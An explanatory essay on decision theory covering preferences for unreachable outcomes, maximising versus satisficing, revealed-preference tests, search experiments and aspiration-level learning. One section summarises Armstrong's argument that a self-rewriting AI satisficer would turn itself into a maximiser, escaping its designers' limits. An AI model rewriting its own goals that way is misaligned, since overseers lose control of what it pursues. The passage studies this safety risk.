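# Preferences an agent cannot act on: maximising, satisficing and the attribution of wants

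## What separates wanting an outcome from being able to reach it?

An agent cannot act on a preference when it has no means of bringing about the outcome it prefers. Such preferences are common. A man with a ruined knee may rank playing professional football above every job he could get, and someone in Lisbon may care a good deal about who wins an election in Canada. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, treats what an agent ranks highest and what it can get as separate facts, and so does economics. Outside those fields, the distinction is less settled. Philosophers disagree about whether a want that could never show in action is a want at all, and in daily life it is often hard to tell whether a friend who has given up on something has stopped wanting it or has only stopped trying.

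### Rankings, options and constraints

An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. An *outcome* is a state of affairs that an agent can rank against others, whether or not she can bring it about. An *option* is something she can choose in her actual situation. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the difference with Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the presidency in 2008, that Apple stock double in value, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. He can rank these outcomes against their alternatives, but he cannot choose any of them.

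An agent's *feasible set* is all the options open to her in a given situation. A *constraint* is anything that keeps an option out of that set, such as lack of money, a law, a missing skill, the limits of a body, or other people's decisions. In the same chapter, a shopper named Jill prefers bread to a banana but takes the banana, because the shop has run out of bread or because she cannot afford it. Her ranking has not changed, but the constraint has removed bread from her feasible set, so she takes the option she ranks highest among those left.

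Beliefs matter too, since people choose among the options they think they have. Romeo could still elope with Juliet, but he thinks she is dead, so he takes poison. It would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to eloping. A false belief that an option is closed can prevent someone from taking it as effectively as a physical obstacle. The example below avoids this complication by using an agent who knows exactly what she can and cannot have.

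A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to an agent, so "Jill prefers bread" is a claim about Jill and leaves open whether bread is better. They are comparative because they involve two items, whereas "Jill wants bread" evaluates only one. Someone can therefore rank an outcome first but find it merely the least bad option, and in ordinary speech few people would say that she wanted it.

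The things an agent ranks also need a full description. For almost everyone, a preference between coffee and beer depends on whether the drink comes with cereal at seven in the morning or after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon. Similarly, "being a surgeon" has to mean a whole working life, including the training, hours and pay. Otherwise the agent's ranking could appear to change when the agent has only begun to picture something different.

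Economists have disagreed about whether a preference has to show in choice. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use the term for a person's mental attitude to the alternatives and introduce choice later, as a separate concept. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, allow preferences over purely hypothetical options, such as the actions a person could take if he became emperor of Rome. Other economists have held that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in what someone chooses.

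### Four jobs

Suppose a woman ranks four jobs from most to least preferred: surgeon, teacher, clerk and driver. Her *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes she prefers more, gives them 100, 70, 50 and 30. She cannot become a surgeon. The reason does not much matter; she may be unable to pay for the training, or a tremor in her hands may rule it out. She can have any of the other three jobs.

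Osborne and Rubinstein, who also use a worker applying for jobs, supply the notation. Let X be the set of all the alternatives she might face, and let A be the part of X from which she actually has to choose. A rational agent with the utility function u then behaves as if she were solving

max {u(x) : x ∈ A}.

The highest value of u is 100 on X, which contains all four jobs, but 70 on A, which contains only teacher, clerk and driver. She can rank being a surgeon, but no option leads to it, so the formula picks out the lower value. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that an agent maximises utility when she ranks no feasible option above the one she chooses. The woman who goes into teaching therefore maximises utility, at 70.

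If every option leads to one outcome for certain, only the order of the 100 and the 70 matters. Suppose that her preferences over a finite set of outcomes are complete (of any two, she holds at least one to be as good as the other) and transitive (if she holds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then she holds x at least as good as z). Then some list of numbers represents her ranking, and any other list in the same order represents it equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Her four jobs could be numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 3, 2 and 1, and she would teach in either case. The gap between surgeon and teacher is 1 on the first scale and 997 on the second, so we cannot yet say that she loses 30 units of anything by being unable to become a surgeon.

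Risk changes this. Suppose she can have the clerk's job for sure, or can take a course that leads, on the toss of a coin, to the teacher's job or the driver's. The expected utility of the course is the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability:

½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50.

That is what the clerk's job is worth to her, so she is indifferent. If the teacher's number rises from 70 to 90, the order of the four jobs stays the same, but the course comes out at 60 and she ought to take it. Choices like this one therefore depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers as well as on their order.

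Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, gave them a meaning by way of lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with three holiday destinations, and it carries over to jobs without trouble. Imagine a lottery between the agent's best outcome and her worst, and adjust the chance of the best until she is indifferent between the lottery and some outcome in the middle. For this woman, with surgeon at 100 and driver at 30, teaching belongs at 70 if she would as soon teach for certain as accept a 4/7 chance of being a surgeon and a 3/7 chance of being a driver:

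4/7 × 100 + 3/7 × 30 = 70.

She is indifferent between the clerk's job, at 50, and a gamble with a 2/7 chance of surgeon and a 5/7 chance of driver. These answers fix the ratios between the gaps, so the step from teacher up to surgeon is one and a half times the step from clerk up to teacher on every acceptable scale. The zero point and the unit remain free, so driver could be set at 0, clerk at 2/7, teacher at 4/7 and surgeon at 1 without losing any information.

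Because the surgeon's post is closed to her, nobody can honestly offer her a lottery ticket with that job as the prize. Lotteries among the three open jobs would fix the positions of those three relative to one another, as the coin toss above already does, but where the surgeon's post falls on the scale depends on what she would accept if such a ticket existed.

Even when the gaps between the numbers are right, there is no absolute amount of utility, so we can't tell from the 30 beside "driver" whether she would find driving pleasant or miserable. The numbers can't be compared between people either. Two women could give identical numbers to all four jobs, and answer every question about lotteries identically, while one thinks of surgery as the fulfilment of her life and the other thinks it the most bearable of four dull ways to earn a living. The 100 beside a closed job therefore doesn't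 measure how much its absence hurts.

### What inaction leaves open

An agent does something when she is both able and willing to do it. If she does not do it, she lacks ability, willingness or both, but the omission alone does not show which. The woman in the example has never operated on anyone. Neither has her neighbour, who once turned down a surgical post at a hospital because she cannot stand blood. Someone who knew only their job histories could not tell why either woman was not a surgeon.

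A fuller record of her choices among the open jobs cannot show how much she wants to be a surgeon. Suppose an observer watches her choose from every combination of those jobs. She takes teacher over clerk, teacher over driver, clerk over driver, and teacher when all three are available. Leaving ties aside, four jobs can be ranked in 24 ways, and these choices rule out 20 of them. The remaining four all rank teacher above clerk and clerk above driver, and differ only in whether surgeon comes first, second, third or last. The same record therefore fits a woman who would most like to be a surgeon and a woman who would rather drive a van. More observations of the same kind cannot narrow the possibilities further, because surgeon is never among her options. Telling whether she is unwilling or unable requires other evidence, such as what happens when the obstacle or the reward changes.

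Suppose, then, that she is teaching and makes no move towards surgery. At least three accounts of her are possible.

She may still rank being a surgeon first. Her numbers are unchanged at 100, 70, 50 and 30, and she teaches because 70 is the most she can get.

Or she may have lowered her *aspiration level*, the level of utility at which an option becomes acceptable to her. On this account she chooses by satisficing, which means taking an option that meets that level, usually the first one she finds. She used to require at least 100 and now accepts 70, but her ranking of the four jobs need not have changed.

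Or she may no longer rank surgeon first. It has fallen to 60, say, and teaching now tops both her full list and her feasible set. The fox in the fable changes his ranking in this way when he cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable and describes people as tending to "adjust their aspirations to their possibilities". That phrase would fit a lowered standard just as well, but the fox has also changed his mind about the grapes. A preference that an agent forms or changes in response to what is feasible is an *adaptive preference*. Such preferences conflict with the usual assumption in economics that an agent's preferences are already in place before she chooses.

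The accounts partly overlap. A woman can still rank surgery first after lowering her standard, but she cannot both rank it first and have stopped doing so. The difference matters to anyone who judges a policy by how far it satisfies people's preferences. They will count opening medical training to her as a gain if she still ranks surgery first, but will see no loss in keeping her out if she has come to prefer teaching. *Sour Grapes* draws the second conclusion for a utilitarian who considers the fox, and treats it as a problem for utilitarianism. Yet on all three accounts she goes to the same school each morning. What follows is about how the accounts differ and what evidence could tell them apart.

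## How does maximising a fixed utility function differ from satisficing?

A maximiser compares all her feasible options and takes the best, while a satisficer stops at one that is good enough. The would-be surgeon of the four-job example has only three jobs to choose from and can compare them in a few seconds, so it is hard to see why she would settle for less than the best. The difference matters more when options arrive one at a time, or when it takes work to find out what each is worth. It also matters when no feasible option can meet her standard.

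### The two procedures

A maximiser's choice depends on her utility function u, which stays fixed, and on her feasible set A, which changes with her constraints. If P(s | a) is the probability that option a leads to outcome s, she solves

max {Σ P(s | a) u(s) : a ∈ A},

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Being a surgeon keeps its 100 in the function, but no option in A gives it any probability, so it drops out of every sum.

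Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), doubted that people choose by maximising a fixed utility function. He saw no evidence that they perform, or could perform, the calculations this requires when a choice is at all complicated, so he proposed a less demanding procedure.

A satisficing agent gives each outcome one of two values, 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, rather than placing outcomes on a long scale. The aspiration level is the boundary between the two. She then picks out a set of outcomes, S′, that are all worth 1, and looks for an option whose possible outcomes all lie in S′. If she finds one, she is sure of a satisfactory result. Several options might pass this test, so Simon adds that an agent who examines options one after another takes the first that passes.

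Starting from the outcomes saves a lot of work, because she need only investigate options that look as if they might lead into S′. Simon's example is a chess player who looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position and doesn't try to evaluate every position he could reach. Simon roughly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he worked through two middle-game positions this way, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

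Simon compares the procedure with a routine step in linear programming, a method of planning under limits that take the form of linear inequalities. His own example is a mobilisation plan limited by the workforce and by steel capacity, but a factory makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose it makes x trucks and y tractors, subject to

2x + y ≤ 100 (labour) and x + 3y ≤ 150 (steel),

and earns 3x + 4y. A plan is feasible if it satisfies both inequalities, and the best feasible plan, 30 trucks and 40 tractors, earns 250. To satisfice at 200, the planner adds a third inequality, 3x + 4y ≥ 200, and looks for any plan that satisfies all three. Twenty trucks and 40 tractors will do. That plan earns 220, and she need not find out whether another earns more. If she demands 260, no plan passes. The aspiration level works like one more constraint, except that the planner has imposed it herself and can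 relax it, which she can't do with the supply of steel.

Suppose that the woman hears of the three open jobs in the order clerk, teacher, driver. As a maximiser she looks at all three and takes teacher, at 70. As a satisficer with an aspiration level of 45 she takes clerk, at 50, because it comes first and meets that level, so she never considers teacher. With a level of 60 she would reject clerk and take teacher, like the maximiser.

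If her aspiration level is 90, S′ contains only being a surgeon, and none of her options leads there, so she finds nothing satisfactory. This can't happen to a maximiser, since any finite feasible set has a best option, however bad. Simon accepts that his procedure doesn't guarantee a solution, so it needs a further rule. He allows the agent to lower her aspiration level or look for options she had not considered. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, use a cruder rule, under which she takes the last option on the list if none is satisfactory. Here she would become a driver, the worst of the three options, valued at 30. The job she cannot have can therefore leave her worse off as a satisficer if she uses it to set her aspiration level, although it made no difference to her choice as a maximiser.

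Simon's test also rejects any option that could have an unsatisfactory outcome. The course that leads to teaching or driving, depending on a coin toss, is worth as much to her as the clerk's job. But with an aspiration level of 45, the clerk's job passes and the course fails, because it could lead to driving, which is unsatisfactory.

### Thresholds that come out of maximising

Simon points out that someone who takes the first option above a threshold may still be maximising. He gives the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, and she would prefer $25,000, but Simon notes that she may never have both offers at once. If she has to accept or refuse each offer before she sees the next, she needs an acceptance price, and Simon works out the best one in an appendix to the paper.

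Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that offers of 100, 200 or 300 (in thousands of dollars) are equally likely, and that a refused offer is gone for good. On the last day she takes whatever comes, so with one day left the sale is worth

(100 + 200 + 300) / 3 = 200.

With two days left she can compare today's offer with the 200 she expects from waiting. She refuses 100, accepts 300 and is indifferent about 200, which makes the sale worth

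(200 + 200 + 300) / 3 ≈ 233.

With three days left, waiting is worth 233. She therefore refuses both 100 and 200 and holds out for 300, and the sale is worth

(233 + 233 + 300) / 3 ≈ 256.

On any day, her best acceptance price equals the expected value of waiting, provided she also sets her later acceptance prices optimally. In this example it falls from 233 to 200, and on the last day she accepts any offer. An onlooker would see her gradually lower her standard, although she has been maximising the expected price throughout.

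A seller who skips the calculation may do nearly as well. If she holds out for at least 200 until the last day, she can expect about 244. With a minimum of 300, she can expect 256, the same as the maximiser. But she can't tell which minimum is better unless she knows the odds, and Simon notes that finding the best acceptance price requires almost complete information about the offers likely on every later day. A seller without that information can start high, watch what comes in and adjust her price until she sells.

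In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) survey more than sixty years of research and conclude that whether satisficing is a mistake depends on the situation. When the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as the seller does here, satisficing typically does worse than optimising. When she cannot foresee all the outcomes, or there are too many possibilities for anyone to compute the best option, satisficing can beat more complex strategies. Salant proves that the best compromise between high utility and a simple choice rule is a form of satisficing that depends on what the agent has already seen.

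If both kinds of agent can use a threshold, the difference has to lie in why they stop. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, describes satisficing and optimising as two stopping rules. In a cafeteria, a satisficer takes the first meal that she finds nutritious and tasty enough. An optimiser carries on to the end of the line, or until she runs out of time, and then takes the best meal she has seen. A subtler optimiser also counts the cost of looking. She stops when

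(chance of finding something better × gain from finding it) − cost of looking further

falls below zero.

Suppose that the woman has the clerk's job in hand and sees a one-in-four chance that further search will turn up the teaching job. The gain would be 20, so searching is worth ¼ × 20 = 5 to her. If searching also involves a loss of 8 on the same scale, the optimiser stops, and so does a satisficer with a level of 45, so an observer who saw only this case could not tell them apart. If the loss is only 2, the optimiser keeps looking, while the satisficer still stops.

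Schmidtz rejects the view that a satisficer is really optimising once the time and effort of searching are included. That view credits people with calculations that they often don't make and lack the information to make. It also leads to a regress, because a shopper would have to search for the best moment to stop looking for a better toothpaste. Toothpaste is not worth that much trouble, and sooner or later she has to accept a stopping point that is near enough to the best one.

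Schmidtz thinks satisficing can make sense when looking for something better takes time, but not when a person already has the better option in front of her. Time spent hunting for a house is time taken from the rest of a person's life, so someone who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible will often satisfice about parts of it. But if a seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 together, and prefers the larger, "it was satisfactory" is no reason to take the smaller, because it is equally true of both. Michael Slote, the philosopher Schmidtz is answering, thinks that taking the smaller offer can still be rational. Schmidtz's argument is stronger, at least where the seller really does prefer the larger sum. A woman who accepts the clerk's job before she hears of the teaching post may be acting sensibly. Her choice is much harder to defend if she holds both offers, would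 rather teach, and becomes a clerk only because that is good enough.

### Is a satisficer a maximiser with a bounded utility function?

Satisficing can also be treated as maximising with a different utility function. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a short post about artificial agents that can rewrite themselves, Armstrong (2011) remarks that an agent whose demands stop at some level of utility "is simply a maximiser with a bounded utility function". If we cap the woman's utility function at her aspiration level of 45, surgeon, teacher and clerk all have a utility of 45, and driver has 30. A maximiser with these utilities who breaks ties in favour of the first option she meets will choose just as the satisficer does.

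When the aspiration level is 90, the equivalence fails. The cap lowers surgeon from 100 to 90 and leaves the other numbers unchanged, so the maximiser teaches, at 70, while the satisficer finds nothing acceptable. Simon's two-valued payoff doesn't restore the equivalence, because all three open jobs then score 0 and a maximiser with that function is indifferent between driving and teaching. Whether this maximiser chooses like the satisficer depends on what further rule the satisficer follows when her search fails.

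It also matters whether the threshold applies to utility or to expected utility. Armstrong separates the two, and his satisficer has a target for expected utility. He imagines an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, its expected utility is 9 and it is content. An agent with utility capped at 9 could still gain by becoming surer, and might count its paperclips obsessively. A commenter on the post writes the difference as min(E[paperclips], 9) against E[min(paperclips, 9)], where E is the expected value. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it meets the target under the first formula but is almost worthless under the second. Similarly, the woman's coin-toss course has an expected utility of 50, which meets a target of 45, but if each outcome's utility is capped at 45, the course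 is worth only ½ × 45 + ½ × 30 = 37.5, less than the clerk's job.

The remark therefore holds for a satisficer whose threshold applies to outcomes and lies within her reach. Armstrong's main argument concerns the other sort, with a target for expected utility. It rests on an inequality:

E(U, if some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U).

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so expected utility is at least as high with a maximiser in charge. Armstrong sets aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target could therefore also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong concludes that people should assume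 a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximiser, unless its designers have found a very good way to forbid this change.

The argument shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, which is weaker than wanting to. If it can reach its target either way, it has no reason to prefer the change, and the outcome depends on which possibility it considers first or on how it breaks ties. One commenter did find a case in which only the change will do, and Armstrong added a mention of it to the post. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she can refuse them and take 10 instead. As a satisficer she knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected utility is

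½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which falls short. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10, and her expected utility would be

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser. The case depends on her choosing one move at a time. If she could commit in advance to refusing the 9, she would reach her target without becoming a maximiser.

Another commenter objected that Armstrong should have included satisfaction in the utility function. If 9 paperclips satisfy the agent, its utility should stop rising at 9, and then it gains nothing by becoming a paperclip maximiser. If its utility is 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11 and 0 otherwise, it has a reason not to become one, since a paperclip maximiser would overshoot that range. Armstrong answered that such an agent is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and they agreed that their only remaining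 disagreement was about terminology.

The two models attribute different preferences to the agent. In Armstrong's model, it still ranks ten paperclips above nine but doesn't pursue the tenth, while in the commenter's first version it no longer cares about the tenth. The woman who became a clerk with an aspiration level of 45 may likewise still think teaching is better, in which case she would take it if she had both offers at once, or she may be indifferent between the two jobs. Simon's two-valued payoff is compatible with either possibility, since he allows that it may only approximate a finer scale of utilities.

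### What observers can learn from choices and from searches

An economist who records only which jobs were open and which one the woman took could get her preferences wrong. Suppose she has an aspiration level of 45 and always comes across the jobs in the order clerk, teacher, driver. She takes clerk whenever it is available, and teacher when the only alternative is driver. A maximiser who ranked clerk first, teacher second and driver third would make the same choices, so an economist who assumed maximising would conclude that the woman would rather be a clerk than a teacher, when in fact she would rather be a teacher.

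If the order in which a satisficer considers jobs varies, she will choose clerk on one occasion and teacher on another from the same set. To an economist who can't see the order, she will appear either fickle or indifferent. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that without further assumptions any pattern of final choices fits the satisficing model.

It helps to record the order in which she sees the jobs. The table shows what she chooses from two lists if she follows Rubinstein and Salant's rule of taking the last option when none is satisfactory.

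| Rule | Clerk, teacher, driver | Driver, teacher, clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Teacher | Teacher |
| Satisficing, level 45 | Clerk | Teacher |
| Satisficing, level 60 | Teacher | Teacher |
| Satisficing, level 90 | Driver | Clerk |

Reversing the list never affects a maximiser who has no ties in her ranking, but it changes the satisficer's choice when her threshold is 45 or 90. When it is 60, she chooses the same job as the maximiser on both lists, because only teacher meets the threshold. A shorter list would distinguish her from the maximiser. If she is offered clerk and then driver, she finds neither satisfactory and takes driver.

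Rubinstein and Salant also identify a property that satisficing shares with maximising, which they call partition independence. A choice rule has this property if cutting any list into two parts, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners always gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that a rule has this property exactly when it amounts to maximising some ranking, possibly with ties, and settling each group of tied options by always taking the first or always taking the last. A satisficer's ranking has two such groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory options. She takes the first satisfactory option or, if there are none, the last unsatisfactory one.

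This result makes more precise the claim that satisficers are maximisers of a special kind. When choosing from lists, a satisficer behaves like a maximiser who recognises only two grades of option. But her choices from lists reveal only those two grades. Teacher and clerk are both satisfactory at 45, so she takes whichever comes first, and her choice doesn't show whether she is indifferent between them or prefers teaching but has stopped looking. In their essay on revealed preference, Rubinstein and Salant argue that economists should use the order of the options wherever they can observe it, as they can with the dishes on a menu or the products in a sales brochure.

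Watching how someone searches reveals more. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions that apply when we can see which options someone examines and in what order. A satisficer should choose the last option she examined, unless she has examined them all. The value of the best option she has seen so far should also predict whether she keeps looking.

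In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) had subjects choose between sums of money, so they could be confident of the subjects' preferences in advance. They wrote out each sum in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, and put 10, 20 or 40 of these strings on a screen. In the first version of the experiment, 22 New York University undergraduates made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round. On the hardest screens, with 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time, but nobody would infer from this that they preferred less money.

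But they might have looked at every option and made mistakes in adding. To find out, the experimenters ran a second version with 76 students and 1,066 choice sets, and recorded how choices developed over time. A student could change her selection as often as she liked within two minutes. Her payment depended on what she had selected at a random moment, which she learned only after the round, so it was in her interest to keep the best option she had found selected throughout.

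Most switches went from a smaller sum to a larger one, as expected if students worked out the options one by one. For 68 of the 76 students, this pattern was clearly stronger than random switching would produce. The experimenters then estimated a threshold for each kind of screen, assuming that all these students shared it. They counted a student as stopping only if she submitted her choice while a better option remained on the screen.

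| Options on screen | Threshold, three operations | Threshold, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and about 78% when they were long, compared with 50% for guessing. A model of the bad-arithmetic explanation, in which students examine every option but make errors, did much worse. It predicted that they would miss the best option 44% of the time on the hardest screens in this version, but they missed it 81% of the time. It also predicted more switches to smaller sums than the students made.

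It is harder to say whether the students were satisficing in Simon's sense or maximising while taking the effort of search into account. Caplin and colleagues show that a maximiser should set her threshold where the expected gain from examining one more option equals the effort of examining it. Longer sums take more effort, so they should lower the threshold, and they did. The number of options on the screen should not affect the threshold, but the students' thresholds rose when there were more options.

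In the version without a time limit, the estimated threshold for short sums rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $16.38 with 40. The values came from a roughly exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, so at a threshold of r dollars one more option brings an expected gain of about 4e^(−r/4) dollars. For both thresholds to be optimal for a student who cares only about expected earnings, examining an option would have to cost roughly 30 cents when there were 10 options and less than 10 cents when there were 40, although the sums were equally hard.

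Because the payment moment was random, further search became less likely to affect a student's earnings as the two minutes passed, so a maximiser should have lowered her threshold. Caplin and colleagues found little sign that students did. Of the observations that could test each model, 32% contradicted a falling threshold and 24% contradicted a fixed one. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where shoppers don't know beforehand what a selection contains, so a larger one can be a good reason to look for longer.

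Other evidence is mixed. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure, and found that their rule for when to stop searching combined features of satisficing and optimal search (*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*).

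## What happens when the target is set as high as the constraints allow?

If the would-be surgeon sets her aspiration level at exactly 70, the utility of the best job she can get, she chooses among the three open jobs just as a maximiser would. But she has to find that figure somehow, and if she already knew it was the best available, she would hardly need a target. Several theories describe how an agent could find it by trial and error, starting with a target that is too high or too low and adjusting it while her valuation of the outcomes stays the same.

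### Lowering the target or widening the search

Simon offered what he called a vague principle about agents who face a series of choices. An agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Suppose the woman starts at 90 and lowers her level by 10 each time she goes through the open jobs without success. She finds nothing at 90 or 80, and at 70 she becomes a teacher. If she starts at 40 instead, both clerk and teacher pass, so she raises the level to 50 and then to 60, where only teacher still passes.

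Simon expected these adjustments to have two effects. Failure lowers the standard until some option meets it, so there will tend to be a satisfactory option, which his static procedure could not guarantee. Success raises the standard so that fewer options pass, and the outcome depends less on which of them the agent meets first. Neither effect guarantees that the agent will reach the best option. If the woman halves her target of 90 after a failure, it falls to 45, and she takes the clerk's job if she hears of it before the teaching post. Simon didn't specify the size of the steps, and thought people probably adjust upwards and downwards differently.

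Simon calls an agent more persistent the more she relies on looking for new options instead of lowering her target. He had given students and friends a problem in which the payoff depended very strongly on an uncertain event. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he allowed, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event.

Whether persistence helps the woman depends on her constraint. If she lacks the money for medical training, a longer search may turn up a scholarship. If her hands shake, no search will make her a surgeon, and with a target of 90 she will keep looking until she finds another job worth 90 to her, if one exists. Simon remarks that we could calculate the best degree of persistence if we could measure payoffs and the cost of finding new options on one scale, but he thinks agents generally don't know those costs.

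### Learning what to expect

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, turned the vague principle into a rule whose long-run effects they could prove. Their agent doesn't know what her options will yield and assigns no probabilities. She only remembers what she chose before and how it turned out. When she faces a problem p, she gives each option a the score

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) [u(r) − H].

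The sum runs over the past cases in which she chose a. In each case, q is the problem she faced and r is the result. The function s(p, q) measures how similar p and q are, from 0 to 1, and H is her aspiration level. Each result counts for the option if it is above H and against it if it is below. An option she has never tried has no cases, so its score is 0. She takes the option with the highest score, so she tries nothing new while a familiar option scores above 0.

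If she faces the same problem every time, all the similarities are 1 and the formula reduces to

U(a) = (times she has chosen a) × (average result of a − H).

After each round she adjusts her aspiration level by a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler call realistic:

new H = α × old H + (1 − α) × (best average result so far),

where α lies between 0 and 1. The rule pulls the target towards the best that any option has delivered on average.

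Suppose the woman works for an agency that lets her choose one of the three open jobs each week, and that a week in a given job is always worth the same to her. She starts with an aspiration level of 100, as if she could still be a surgeon, and gives equal weight to the old target and the best average (α = ½). All three jobs are tied at 0 in the first week, so let her begin with teaching.

| Week | Aspiration level | Teacher's score | Clerk's score | Driver's score | Her choice |
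|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Teacher |
| 2 | 85 | −15 | 0 | 0 | Clerk |
| 3 | 77.5 | −7.5 | −27.5 | 0 | Driver |
| 4 | 73.75 | −3.75 | −23.75 | −43.75 | Teacher |
| 5 | 71.88 | −3.75 | −21.88 | −41.88 | Teacher |
| 6 | 70.94 | −2.81 | −20.94 | −40.94 | Teacher |

The high target makes her try every job once, and from the fourth week on she always teaches. Her target keeps falling towards 70 but never reaches it, so teaching is never fully satisfactory, only less disappointing than the other jobs. She also re-scores past weeks as her target moves. Her first week of teaching counts for −15 in week 2 and −7.5 in week 3, although its utility is 70 throughout.

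If she is unrealistic and holds her target at 100, each week in a job lowers that job's score, by 30 for teaching, 50 for clerking and 70 for driving. She switches whenever one job's total falls below another's, so over time the totals stay roughly level. She therefore spends about 49% of her weeks teaching, 30% as a clerk and 21% driving, for an average utility of about 56. With a target of 1,000 she would spend close to a third of her time in each job, because all three are about equally bad compared with 1,000. Measuring every week against an unreachable target therefore lowers this agent's average utility considerably, whereas a maximiser loses nothing by ranking an unreachable outcome first.

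A low target fails in a different way. Suppose she starts at 40 and happens to take the clerk's job first. Her aspiration level rises to 45, then 47.5, and on towards 50, but the clerk's job stays above it, so she remains a clerk and never finds out what teaching is like.

### Why she has to aim too high

To avoid getting stuck, the agent has to be ambitious as well as realistic. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove a theorem about each of two ways of being ambitious. They assume that the agent faces the same problem for ever, with a finite number of options. Each option's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean and variance, as with a row of slot machines whose odds the player doesn't know.

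In the first theorem she starts with a high target. For any set of options, if the target starts high enough, the share of rounds in which she picks an option with the highest expected utility tends to 1 with a probability as close to 1 as we like. How high the target must start depends on the options, which she doesn't know, so any starting target may be too low.

When results vary, trying each option once isn't enough, since she might have an unusually bad first week as a teacher. Her target must stay high until she has tried everything often enough for the averages to be reliable. If that takes ten trials of each of three jobs, she keeps it high for 60 weeks in the proof. If she moves her target halfway towards the best average each week, the proof's bound puts the starting target above the lowest likely payoff by more than 10¹⁸ times the range of likely payoffs. If she moves it only 1%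 of the way each week, less than four times the range is enough. The bound is sufficient, and a lower target may often work, but it shows how quickly a fast-adjusting agent stops experimenting.

The second kind of ambition is to raise the target again from time to time. In certain rounds the agent ignores the averaging rule and sets H a fixed amount above the best average so far. These rounds must keep recurring forever, but their share of all rounds must tend to 0, as it would if they fell in weeks 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

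Suppose the woman stuck in the clerk's job raises her target in week 10 to 10 above her best average. Her target is now 60, so her nine weeks as a clerk score 9 × (50 − 60) = −90, while the two jobs she hasn't tried score 0. If she tries teaching, the following week her target is 65 and teaching scores 5, so she stays. At later resets she will be dissatisfied with teaching too, and will spend a few weeks in worse jobs before her target comes down again. Because resets become rarer, the share of her total time spent in those weeks shrinks towards zero.

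The second theorem holds with probability 1 for every starting level and every set of distributions that meets the assumptions. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that "it is more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations". They compare the resets to the noise in simulated annealing, an optimisation method that occasionally moves to a worse solution so that the search does not settle on one that is merely better than its neighbours.

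Both theorems concern the long run and don't show how long the agent will take. That limits what they show about someone choosing a career, who may make the choice only two or three times. Gilboa and Schmeidler think realism and ambition are plausible traits in general, though they don't claim that everyone has them. They also point out that these traits lead to the best choice when a problem repeats.

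The first theorem also depends on re-scoring. If the agent kept her original scores, an excellent option that she tried while her target was enormous might score so low that she never went back to it. The second theorem would still hold without re-scoring, because the resets make her return to every option infinitely often.

The total and average scores can also be read as measuring different things. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe a man who chooses a restaurant every day. When a guest with only one evening in town asks him for the best one, he names it, but he won't go there himself because he was there yesterday. His total score for a restaurant guides where he eats tonight and can reflect boredom or habit, while his average score reflects what he thinks of the place. So an observer who sees him eat elsewhere can't conclude that he has changed his opinion of the one he recommended.

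### When options resemble one another

In the agency example, the woman learns nothing about clerical work from a bad week of driving. But many options are related. A shopkeeper who has tried a price of $20 has a fair idea of what would happen at $20.01. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected their result to carry over to such cases, with the agent counting what happened at one price as evidence about nearby prices. Guerdjikova (2008), in *Case-based learning with different similarity functions*, showed that in general it doesn't. If similarity is a concave function, the agent in the limit chooses only options at the edge of the range.

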